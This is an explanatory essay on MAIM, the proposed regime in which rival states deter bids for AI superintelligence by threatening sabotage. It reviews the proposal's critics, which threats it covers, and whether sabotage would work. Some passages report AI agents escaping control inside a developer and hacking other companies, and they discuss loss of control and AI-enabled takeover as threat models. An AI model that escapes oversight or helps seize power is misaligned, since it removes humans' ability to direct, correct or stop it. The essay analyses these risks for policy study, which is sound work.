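# What mutual-deterrence regimes for advanced AI are meant to prevent

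## What is a mutual-deterrence regime for advanced AI?

A mutual-deterrence regime for advanced AI is a standoff in which rival states hold back from the most dangerous AI projects because each expects the others to sabotage any such project before it succeeds. It requires no treaty, only that each state can see and damage what the others are building, and that the others believe it would. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, rivals respond with preventive sabotage when a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this sabotage a "maiming attack", meaning any state action that disables or degrades the project, from covert interference with its software to a military strike on its buildings.

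The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff, and most of the vocabulary comes from there too.

### Deterrence and the nuclear precedent

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making its expected result worse for the actor than holding back. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty after the act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act likely to fail. A thief may leave a bicycle alone because the police catch thieves and the courts fine them, which is punishment, or because the lock would take an hour to cut, which is denial. With nuclear weapons, a promise to destroy the attacker's cities in return is punishment, and a missile shield that would stop most of the incoming warheads is denial, since the attacker would use up its missiles and gain little.

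Mutual assured destruction (MAD) deters by threat of punishment. Neither of two nuclear powers attacks, because the other could still destroy it in return. In 1953, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, compared the United States and the Soviet Union to "two scorpions in a bottle". The columnist Andreas Kluth recalls this image in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*.

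The doctrine requires each side to be able to retaliate even after a surprise attack. If one side could destroy all of the other's missiles and bombers first, the threat of retaliation would not deter it. A nuclear power therefore needs a second-strike capability, a retaliatory force that survives an attack. The United States first achieved this by keeping bombers on alert and some of them always in the air, which was expensive, and enemy defences might still have shot them down on the way to their targets. Missile submarines, the first of which entered American service in 1959, worked better because no attacker could count on finding all of them.

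Defence can therefore be dangerous. If a state builds shelters for its whole population, or a missile shield that works, it has less to fear from retaliation, so its rival has more reason to fear an attack. This was a large part of why the two superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

### Superintelligence and strategic monopoly

MAIM concerns superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term and a much lower bar, often meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of a typical person. AI capabilities do not all arrive together. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), an interview for the podcast Lawfare Daily, Hendrycks guessed that AI would do most of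 the work on publishable mathematics before he had a robot that could fold his laundry. He thought that for the next few years it would often be more useful to talk about particular risky skills, such as expert virology, than about AGI.

The route to superintelligence that most worries Hendrycks and his co-authors is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design the next generation. AI that assists human researchers does not count. Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues a rough picture of the scale. He estimated that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers at the time. An AI that was good at AI research could run in 100,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed. That is the labour of ten million researchers, or 50,000 times the original staff. Progress would speed up by far less than that, because experiments also need chips and time, which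 copying researchers does not supply. But even a small fraction of a 50,000-fold speedup might turn a narrow lead into one that no rival could close, and the deterrence argument depends on such a lead being possible.

Such a lead might give one state a strategic monopoly, meaning power over all others, including the power to overcome their nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks suggested that AI might make the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, or locate mobile missile launchers, and that a superintelligence might design a missile defence that works. Any of these would weaken the second-strike capability on which MAD depends. Nobody has shown that such breakthroughs are possible. Hendrycks argues for caution because a state that felt safe next to a rival's superintelligence would be betting that there is little military technology left to discover.

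Two other sceptics, the policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubted that one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that a recursion could speed up one side's research so sharply that a gap of months would no longer rule out such an advantage. Whether they are right depends on how much a full recursion would speed up research, and nobody has run one.

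### Why an AI project makes a target

The industry that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, is unusually exposed. Developers train these systems on specialised chips that Hendrycks says cost more than $30,000 each, and the supply chain for the chips ends in Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block that chain for months or years. The chips sit in datacenters that are so large and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground, out of reach of conventional weapons, and cannot hide them from satellites. An attacker might be able to stop a datacenter just by disabling the power plant next to it. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he thought missile strikes would be "pretty needless".

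A rival can also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and so get the model without paying to train it. (Some developers publish their weights; a model whose weights anyone can download is called open-weight.) In 2025, companies that kept their weights secret did not protect them very well. Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and Hendrycks claimed that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would let a foreign intelligence agency read basically everything going on at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A rival that steals weights or reads messages doesn't stop a project by doing so, but it learns when there is one to stop.

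These judgements come from MAIM's own advocates, whose proposal depends on AI projects being easy to sabotage. The physical claim is hard to dispute, since a very large building with a very large power supply is visible and fragile. The claim about lax security could become outdated sooner, because a company can tighten its computer security much faster than it can move a datacenter underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending against all of these weaknesses would take so much time and effort that a developer who tried would fall behind.

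### The paper and its three-part plan

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* on 5 March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

They wrote partly to oppose a proposal, circulated the year before, for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The United States would widen its lead, build superintelligence first and then, as Hendrycks put it to Frazier and colleagues, tell every other country what to do. He objected that China was now too close for anyone to assume a substantial American lead, and that no government could run such a programme in secret, since satellites would pick out a trillion-dollar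 datacenter in the desert and people would notice several hundred top researchers going missing. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a companion essay published in TIME the week of the release, dates the narrowing of the American lead to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek unveiled its R1 model. Hendrycks also had the more modest motive of wanting there to be "at least something lying around" when officials started asking what to do about AI, which he expected to happen quite suddenly.

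The plan combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is meant for the great powers, and nonproliferation for terrorists and other rogue actors. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities, or the means to build them, from actors who do not yet have them, and the plan anticipates that Washington and Beijing will have common interests in this. A threat of sabotage would do little against a terrorist group. In Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky says that deterrence requires a capacity to hurt the other party and works much less well on such groups than on states.

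Competitiveness concerns a state's own strength. The summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists AI in the armed forces, domestic chip production, legal rules for AI agents (systems that act on a person's behalf) and policies to soften the economic disruption of automation. The list includes domestic chip production because of the dependence on Taiwan. Hendrycks, relying on forecasters, put the chance of a Chinese invasion within the decade at 20 percent or more, and an invasion would deprive the United States of its main advantage. So the plan does not require states to stop developing AI or competing over it. Among the dangers the paper lists, the threat of sabotage applies directly to those that come from a state's own bid for superintelligence.

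The argument behind that threat starts with a state that is close to building superintelligence. If the state keeps control of the system, it can use it to dominate its rivals, and they cannot rely on a promise that it won't. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. If the state loses control, so that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the system, its rivals are in danger too. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect. Because AI projects are easy to damage, they will threaten to disable this one and, if the threat fails, carry it out.

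The argument appeals because governments don't have to agree about whether anyone can control a superintelligence. A government that thinks control is possible has reason to intervene because a rival could use the system to dominate it, while one that doubts this has reason to intervene because the rival could lose control of the system. But both have to believe that superintelligence is near, and convincing them of that would be hard.

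### Prevention in place of retaliation

MAIM resembles MAD less than its acronym suggests. Under MAD a state strikes back after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts first, while the rival's project is still unfinished and even if the rival has attacked no one. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this and cite American action to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. MAIM's advocates call such action both "preemptive" and "preventive". Strategists usually reserve "preemptive" for strikes against an attack that is about to begin and "preventive" for strikes against a threat that is still growing, so "preventive" generally fits better. MAIM deters mostly by denial, because sabotage makes the rival's bid fail. The chips and money the rival loses are an additional deterrent.

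Wildeford and Delaney objected that MAIM lacks assured retaliation and the ability to tell who attacked, both of which make MAD reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are standards for retaliatory deterrence and do not apply to MAIM. A state that disables a rival's project has got what it wanted whether or not anyone learns who did it, and it does not need a force that can survive a first strike. The reply seems right, but it also removes much of the support that the comparison with MAD appeared to give MAIM. Under MAD, nobody has to act until there is a large missile attack, which is fairly unmistakable. Under MAIM, a government has to judge how far a rival's research has got and what the rival means to do with it, and act on that judgement, so the decades without a nuclear war are not much evidence that governments can do this well.

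MAIM does share one requirement with MAD, that both sides stay vulnerable. Shelters and missile shields unsettle MAD because they protect a side from retaliation. MAIM depends on the threat of sabotage, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They also claim less for MAIM's durability. MAD has lasted since the Cold War, whereas they hope MAIM will hold for "some years", until states can move to something they can verify.

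### A description and a policy

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as a description of how states relate to each other and as a policy governments should adopt, but their statements differ on whether it already exists. In the paper's abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, while in an appendix they write that it "may soon exist". The TIME essay forecasts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility. Two weeks after publication, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think the idea had been on China's radar.

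The later, weaker versions are easier to believe. Deterrence depends on what an opponent expects, so a threat that nobody in the Chinese government has thought of cannot be deterring it. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, crediting the writer Robert Wright, commented that on current projections the time for a rational adversary to sabotage American projects had already come, yet nobody seemed to be doing it. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since good covert sabotage looks like an ordinary fault and governments may not have believed that superintelligence was close. If they did not believe it, however, MAIM would not yet have described an existing regime.

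The TIME essay calls on the United States to make clear that it will respond to any rival's destabilising AI project, and to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign AI programmes to back this threat. The Center for AI Safety published a supporter's appeal to policymakers to carry out the whole strategy. The proposal also includes measures to keep sabotage from turning into war. For example, states would build datacenters away from cities so that an attack on the power supply would not also black out a population.

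By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja had separated the two readings. They now expect "unstructured preemption" by default, in which frightened states sabotage each other on poor information. MAIM is their name for the more stable arrangement that governments could build from it. That arrangement would use red lines (activities or thresholds that a state says, or lets others infer, will provoke a response), an escalation ladder of ordered steps from mild to severe, and verification, which means checking by agreed means that another party's AI activity matches what that party claims. This is clearer than the March paper, in which a heading calls MAIM itself the default, but it leaves advocates with more to prove. If superintelligence is near and would be decisive, it is fairly easy to accept that rivals would be tempted to sabotage it. It is much harder to say whether governments could turn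 that temptation into a system that restrains both sides without causing the war they hoped to avoid.

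## Which dangers are on the list, and which is deterrence itself meant to stop?

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the dangers of advanced AI into strategic competition between states, terrorism, and loss of control. A figure in the longer "expert version" of their paper, revised in April 2025, breaks these into six threats and pairs each with one of the strategy's three parts. Deterrence is paired with only two of the threats. The figure does not show who would have to behave differently in each case, but the measures the paper proposes make this fairly clear.

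| Threat | Heading | Assigned response | Whose behaviour must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state uses AI to develop superweapons that upset the balance of power | Strategic competition | Deterrence | Rival governments that might bid for dominance |
| Humans lose control of an intelligence recursion | Loss of control | Deterrence | Governments and developers that might start one |
| Terrorists use AI to carry out attacks | Terrorism | Nonproliferation | Those who hold the chips, model weights and skills that terrorists would need |
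| Someone unleashes AI agents that nobody can then rein in | Loss of control | Nonproliferation | Those who hold or publish the models that could run such agents |
| Economic power comes to rest on AI and the chips that run it | Strategic competition | Competitiveness | The state's own government and industry |
| People gradually hand so much over to AI that they cannot take it back | Loss of control | Competitiveness | The state's own government, companies and public |

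Hendrycks and colleagues worry about superweapons that would give one state a strategic monopoly. The economic threat is slower. A country's wealth has long depended heavily on the size of its workforce, but if AI does much of the work, wealth may come to depend on how many AI chips the country has. Sabotaging a Chinese datacenter would not give the United States a chip industry, so the United States has to address this threat at home.

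Loss of control appears three times, each time with a different response, because the causes differ. A government can decide whether to allow an intelligence recursion, and a rival's threat might influence that decision. One person with a copy of a model might release a dangerous AI agent, and that person probably has no datacenter worth attacking. Control could also erode gradually as companies, armies and public offices each give a few more tasks to AI because it is cheaper or better, until they can no longer manage without it. This erosion involves no single decision that a threat could change. At most, therefore, MAIM could prevent loss of control through recursion.

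Gradual erosion seems to fit poorly under competitiveness. Some competitiveness policies, such as legal rules for AI agents, would help to limit it. But the same part of the plan calls for more AI in the armed forces, and competition is one of the main reasons organisations hand work over to AI.

### Intent and capability

The choice between deterrence and nonproliferation depends on whether a threat could change the actor's mind. Hendrycks and colleagues think threats can restrain the intent of great powers. Some rogue actors may be ready to lose everything, so the strategy for them has to be to limit their capabilities instead.

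Nuclear policy has had a similar division since the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other with missiles, and both backed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was meant to keep the bomb from states that did not have it.

Nonproliferation requires changes from exporters who might sell chips to a front company, laboratories that store model weights carelessly, and developers who let anyone use a model with dangerous capabilities. It does not require terrorists to change their minds. Most of the people who must act differently mean no harm, and most are within reach of ordinary law. Nonproliferation is therefore a very different kind of policy from threatening to disable another great power's datacenter.

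Hendrycks and colleagues count small pariah states among the rogue actors, so the dividing line is not simply between states and everyone else. Presumably they do so because such a state has few large AI projects for a rival to sabotage and might do a lot of damage with a stolen model. The line therefore depends on a judgement about which governments respond to threats, and governments are likely to disagree about particular cases.

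Deterrence and nonproliferation also overlap more in the paper's text than in its figure. The figure lists recursion under deterrence, but Hendrycks and colleagues discuss technical safeguards for a recursion under nonproliferation. They also make controls on chip smuggling a condition of MAIM. They reason that a standoff works only among actors who respond to threats, so it would lose much of its value if regimes or groups that don't respond obtained large numbers of chips.

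Even if the United States and China deterred each other perfectly, that would not hinder a terrorist group with a stolen or freely downloaded model. The claim that MAIM prevents terrorism is therefore true only if "MAIM" means the whole strategy rather than deterrence alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors make this distinction in their TIME essay, which describes MAIM as "supplemented by robust nonproliferation" and by investment in American industry.

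### The shorter list of September 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja's restatement of September 2025 covers far fewer dangers. It concentrates on one state's dominance through superintelligence and on intelligence recursion, including the loss of control that a recursion might bring. It no longer covers terrorism, agents that someone unleashes, the gradual erosion of control or the shift in economic power, and it omits nonproliferation as a policy. The remaining two threats are almost exactly the ones that the March paper assigned to deterrence.

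This is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind about terrorism. Hendrycks and Khoja were replying to critics of MAIM, who had mostly attacked the idea of sabotage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates only the argument about great powers and sabotage, which doesn't involve terrorists. The narrow reading was also there from the start. When Hendrycks appeared on the Lawfare podcast in March, the host introduced MAIM as a response to just two dangers, domination by one state and loss of control.

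The March figure shows the two remaining dangers, superweapons and the loss of control of a recursion, as separate threats. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja connect them, calling a recursion "the most plausible path to AI dominance" and also a plausible path to losing control. A rival would then have a single activity to watch for and threaten.

But a threat aimed at recursion would miss a state that reached dominance some other way, perhaps with human researchers still in charge. How much this matters depends on whether slower progress could give anyone a decisive lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it probably could not, because superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage only if capability jumps extremely quickly. If it improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level, or see what was coming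 and interfere.

That supports the September emphasis, but it works better for China than for Russia. A state can keep pace only if it has a serious AI programme of its own, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe Russia's as weak. To Russia, slow American progress toward superintelligence might look nearly as threatening as fast progress. The March list covers that case because the danger it names is the superweapons, however a state acquires them.

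### Dangers missing from the list

War between great powers is not one of the six threats. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a consequence of destabilising AI projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja say they hope to prevent both the projects and the conflict that would result. This is reasonable but incomplete, because AI could also lead to war without any bid for dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists war as a danger in its own right, alongside being overtaken by a rival and losing control.

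Some of the routes to war that Rendall and colleagues describe need no superintelligence. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a nuclear state that was falling behind might let a machine decide whether to launch. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, as a precedent. AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence, disagree about who was stronger, and both go to war expecting to win. A threat to sabotage the most advanced projects would do little about either problem.

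Accidents at a developer are harder to classify. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a LessWrong post marking the anniversary of the book of that name, reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Yudkowsky has long argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and the post is written to persuade, but OpenAI has acknowledged the July attack. In the post's account, no terrorist had stolen the agents, and no state was using them in a bid for dominance.

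Hendrycks and colleagues discuss accidents in the nonproliferation chapter, where the remedy is technical safeguards. Accidents fit only loosely under the threat the paper describes as agents that someone unleashes. Most of nonproliferation consists of keeping chips and weights away from outsiders, but OpenAI's agents were already where they were supposed to be. The developers had to change their behaviour, and the paper's rule about states and rogue actors has little bearing on them.

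The most serious omission is the use of AI to seize power inside one's own state. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might sustain a totalitarian regime, and they discuss how automation could concentrate wealth and authority. They also use the words "dramatic coup", but in a passage about people ceding control to AI. None of the six threats is a seizure of power by a government, a company or a faction at home, so they assign no response to this danger.

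An argument for including it was already available to Hendrycks and colleagues, who thank Katzke for contributing to their draft. Three months earlier, Katzke and Futerman had argued that an AI able to overwhelm foreign armies would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks and balances could withstand. A race makes this worse because developers have to work quickly and in secret, which leaves the public no say. To win, a state would therefore have to avoid a war, keep control of its superintelligence, and then survive as a democracy under whoever commanded the system.

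*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why AI might remove an old safeguard against tyranny. Dictators have always needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can refuse. A dictator with AI systems that did these jobs and followed orders would need far fewer supporters. Automated armies would make coups easier for similar reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger could come from foreign enemies, employees of the companies that build the armies, or leaders already in office (a "self-coup").

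*Superintelligence Strategy* leaves domestic takeover off its list of dangers. This is hard to explain by a focus on security between states alone, because the list includes the economic effects of AI and the gradual erosion of control, both of which are largely domestic. A better defence is that deterrence would also deal with part of the problem as a side effect. If rivals sabotage a project before it produces a superintelligence, nobody in the project's own country can use that superintelligence to take over.

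The protection would be incomplete, because a coup at home might require AI much less capable than superintelligence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally, includes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model. With nobody overseeing them, they begin to use it to consolidate power. Because they need only a handful of people, there are fewer conspirators who might talk than in a traditional coup.

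A foreign government might never learn of such a plot, and if it did, it might welcome the turmoil in a rival state. Denying capability to outsiders doesn't help much either, since the executive already has the model. Tighter security against spies could even leave fewer people able to notice what the executive was doing. Stopping such a plot would take oversight from inside the company and from its own government. Government oversight would fail in a self-coup, because the officials in charge of it would be the plotters.

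## How is the threat of sabotage supposed to stop a bid for AI supremacy?

The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter the leading state by convincing it that a bid for supremacy would fail. Suppose the United States is ahead and considering such a bid. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, sole possession of superintelligence would give it decisive weapons, and its rivals can foresee this and disable the project before the United States finishes it. If the American government understands this, it expects to lose the project and gain nothing, so it holds back.

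The argument works only if every step holds. Rivals would not risk a confrontation over a lead that hardly mattered, and a leader would not fear rivals who could do little damage. Some steps are much easier to check than others. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so its value is a guess, but governments have had more than a year and a half to act on the theory, so there is already a record of their behavior to check.

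### What sole possession would be worth

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with subnuclear dominance would win any contest short of nuclear war, perhaps with better drones and cyberweapons, but its rivals could still destroy its cities if it pushed them too far. A state with a strategic monopoly would have overcome its rivals' nuclear forces as well. The difference matters because states often tolerate a rival's stronger army. Hendrycks and Khoja describe many traditional military asymmetries as "costly but bearable", but argue that a rival's sole access to superintelligence would not be bearable.

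Proponents of these regimes worry more about the speed of invention than about any particular superweapon. A state with superhuman AI scientists could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else could copy or counter them. Its advantage could therefore be large even if one imagined weapon would fail.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, gave three reasons to expect a small advantage anyway. AI had advanced at a manageable pace since 2022, and when they wrote, in April 2025, China was only about six months behind. A state that fell further behind could steal the leader's model weights, and they thought China very likely could do so if it wanted to. Nuclear powers could also probably harden their forces against an AI-enabled first strike, so they could still retaliate without leading in AI. According to an article on Lawfare, a website about law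 and national security, new weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries with the means to build them, and AI should spread even faster because digital technology is easy to copy.

Defenders answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has speculated about doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a six-month lead would equal five. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, which is rapid spread by historical standards but might be far too slow here.

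This is a good answer to the point about small leads, if a recursion does speed up research that much. It also partly answers the point about theft, because stolen weights would go out of date within weeks and the thief would still need enough chips to run the model on the same scale. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's essay counted theft as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between states. Theft may have that effect, but a leader who expects only theft still gets to finish the project, so the threat of theft deters much less than the threat of sabotage.

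A faster research programme does not eliminate the other side's nuclear weapons, though. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear force and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, points out that AI scientists' discoveries would still have to be validated and turned into manufactured goods, so many of the advantages would take years to arrive. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, may be too complicated for more intelligence to produce proportionate gains.

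So subnuclear dominance is considerably more plausible than strategic monopoly. This is a problem for the deterrence argument, because Katzke and Futerman seem right that an advantage over a nuclear power is not decisive unless it undermines that power's ability to retaliate. A government that still had a working nuclear deterrent would have much less reason to risk a war over a datacenter. But it would be acting on its fears, which could be mistaken. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

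### Whether rivals would see it coming and act

Hendrycks and Khoja think governments need no special foresight. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units prepare attacks on it even when little is at stake, because that is their job. They add that many American security analysts already understand AI's strategic importance, and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are just as alert.

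That assumption may be prudent for an American planner, but it is not evidence of what Chinese analysts think. Officials also prepare attacks routinely, which is very different from ordering one. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a government would need to be very confident that a rival was about to dominate it, and that most people today see training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a datacenter as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But that norm changed after Hiroshima had shown everybody what an atomic bomb did. There may be no comparable demonstration of a superintelligence until it is too late to sabotage the project.

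Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They also expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experienced it. But they allow that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing runaway improvement.

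The history of attacks on nuclear programmes mostly supports the doubters. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Nor did Iran, whose programme Hendrycks and Khoja cite as their precedent. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet programme. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's and decided against it. The TIME essay finds the nuclear history encouraging because the pursuit of a monopoly eventually gave way to a stable standoff. But that standoff arose without sabotage, because a rival caught up. On the other hand, the Americans of 1949 faced the loss of an advantage, whereas a state that believed the MAIM argument would face permanent domination and might accept much greater risks to prevent it.

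Katzke and Futerman name three situations in which a state could race without much danger of attack: its adversaries don't understand what superintelligence means, it keeps the project secret, or its adversaries believe they can win the race themselves. They mention these to show how dangerous racing normally is. But a government that is six months behind could plausibly believe it can still win. It might well put its effort into catching up rather than attacking, with good reason, since sabotage invites sabotage in return.

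The leader can also try to calm its rivals. Promises of peaceful use might not win their trust, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States might avert a preventive war just by making its adversaries somewhat more confident that it would not trample them. This seems reasonable, because a nervous government only has to conclude that waiting is less dangerous than attacking. A state might therefore avoid sabotage by reassuring its rivals while continuing its project.

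### Whether sabotage would work

The case for vulnerability rests on timing as well as on the exposed buildings, fragile chip supply and poor computer security already described. A developer could address each of these weaknesses by burying or dispersing its datacenters, guarding their power supply, stockpiling chips and vetting its staff. But if this is as slow and costly as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a leader can avoid losing the project to sabotage only by giving up the lead that made the bid worth attempting.

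This dilemma applies when the lead is short. A state with a two-year lead could spend one year hardening its facilities and still be ahead. The claim that protection cannot come in time is therefore strongest when states are close together, while the fear of a monopoly is greatest when they are far apart. Both concerns could apply if a recursion turned a short lead into a long one, which might happen before any state had time to harden its facilities.

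Mazarr doubts that either side could do enough damage. He and two RAND colleagues counted hundreds of AI-related targets in each country, and thought that neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. This is a fair objection to a plan for stopping a country's AI industry, but a weaker one to a plan for stopping a single enormous project, if that project really depends on a few sites. Wildeford and Delaney expect projects to become less dependent on a few sites, because developers are getting better at spreading training across several locations and could move the work or rebuild after an attack.

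*Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviews the methods of sabotage one by one. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and restore the last good copy. Malicious software that destroys hardware would have to spread through many kinds of machine under different operators, and somebody could switch off the power before it got far. Stuxnet, the most famous program of this kind, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Missiles would also have difficulty reaching all the hardware, and they carry a far greater risk of war.

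Abecassis concludes that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. He had seen this happen in tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments and companies in an AI crisis. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both programmes slowed down but continued. He had encountered no exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample. The participants and organisers were also guessing about how well sabotage works, so the exercises are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

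Delay may be more useful than MIRI allows. A monopoly depends on being ahead of everyone else. If a leader is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back a year, it loses the monopoly even though its project continues. If both sides sabotage each other about equally, both slow down but their relative positions stay much the same. MAIM's advocates could accept that result, at least for a while, since they only hope to prevent a monopoly for some years.

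The advocates also want states to stay vulnerable, but other strategists recommend the opposite. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure so that nobody can launch a successful first strike on it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. This advice would appeal to any government that feared attack and any company that wanted to protect its models from theft. States can therefore partly choose how vulnerable they are, and the state that is ahead has the strongest reason to protect itself.

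If it did, the standoff might become more dangerous before it disappeared. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, considers what would happen if advanced projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. Missiles would be the only credible threat left, and a rival would lose the mild first steps it could have used to signal its alarm.

### Seven conditions that hold for nuclear weapons

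Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation so likely that nobody attacks. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and are unsure whether it has the other three.

| Condition | With nuclear weapons | With AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| There is a clear red line | A missile launch is unmistakable | Absent, because progress comes in small steps |
| The other side can see the act in time | Warning systems detect incoming missiles | Absent, because projects may be hidden or hard to assess |
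| The victim knows who attacked | It can trace the missiles | Absent, because AI could imitate another state's methods |
| The ability to retaliate survives | Some weapons outlast a first strike | Uncertain |
| Retaliation succeeds | Devastation is close to certain | Uncertain, because developers can move or rebuild |
| The weapons stay under control | Warheads do nothing until someone launches them | Uncertain, because an AI might escape |
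| Both sides understand all this | They have for decades | Absent so far |

Because MAIM works by prevention, it doesn't require forces that can survive an attack or knowledge of who attacked. The danger that an AI escapes control would make a standoff between two finished superintelligences precarious, but under MAIM it gives rivals another reason to stop a project before it produces a superintelligence.

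The remaining conditions are a red line, visibility, a successful attack and a shared understanding of the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja find comparisons with nuclear deterrence unhelpful in general, but they cannot dismiss these four as easily, because MIRI derives nearly the same requirements from general theories of deterrence, without assuming nuclear weapons. The deterring state must be able to monitor and communicate its red line, and its rival must believe that the deterring state has the means and the will to act. MIRI adds that the threatened loss must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain. The nuclear list leaves this condition implicit.

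### What the leader would weigh

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding that last condition is. Suppose that a state racing without interference has a 90 percent chance of keeping control of its superintelligence, an outcome worth 100 to it, and a 10 percent chance of losing control, an outcome worth −200. On average, the race is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. If a rival's sabotage succeeds, the state is left with −10, the money and chips it has wasted. If p is the chance that sabotage succeeds, attempting the race is worth 70 × (1 − p) − 10 × p, or 70 − 80p, on average.

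If the state loses nothing by holding back, it should do so when 70 − 80p is less than zero, so sabotage must succeed more than 87.5 percent of the time. That is a high bar for methods that nobody has tried on a frontier AI project, but it is possible to meet.

A state might also lose something by holding back, however. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that a state which halts its own AI development loses "essentially the same" as one whose rival sabotages it, because either way it loses the programme. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the objection in their reply to critics. If holding back also means a loss of 10 in the example, no success rate below 100 percent deters the racer, because even successful sabotage would leave it no worse off than giving up.

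A rival could restore deterrence by adding a penalty. When sabotage succeeds 80 percent of the time, racing is worth 16 more than holding back (6 versus −10). If the penalty comes only with successful sabotage, it has to be greater than 20, because the state suffers it only four times in five. That is twice the value of the wasted chips and money, and a penalty of that size would have to fall on something other than the AI project. MIRI warns that this would turn a relatively stable deterrence by denial into a much more dangerous deterrence by punishment.

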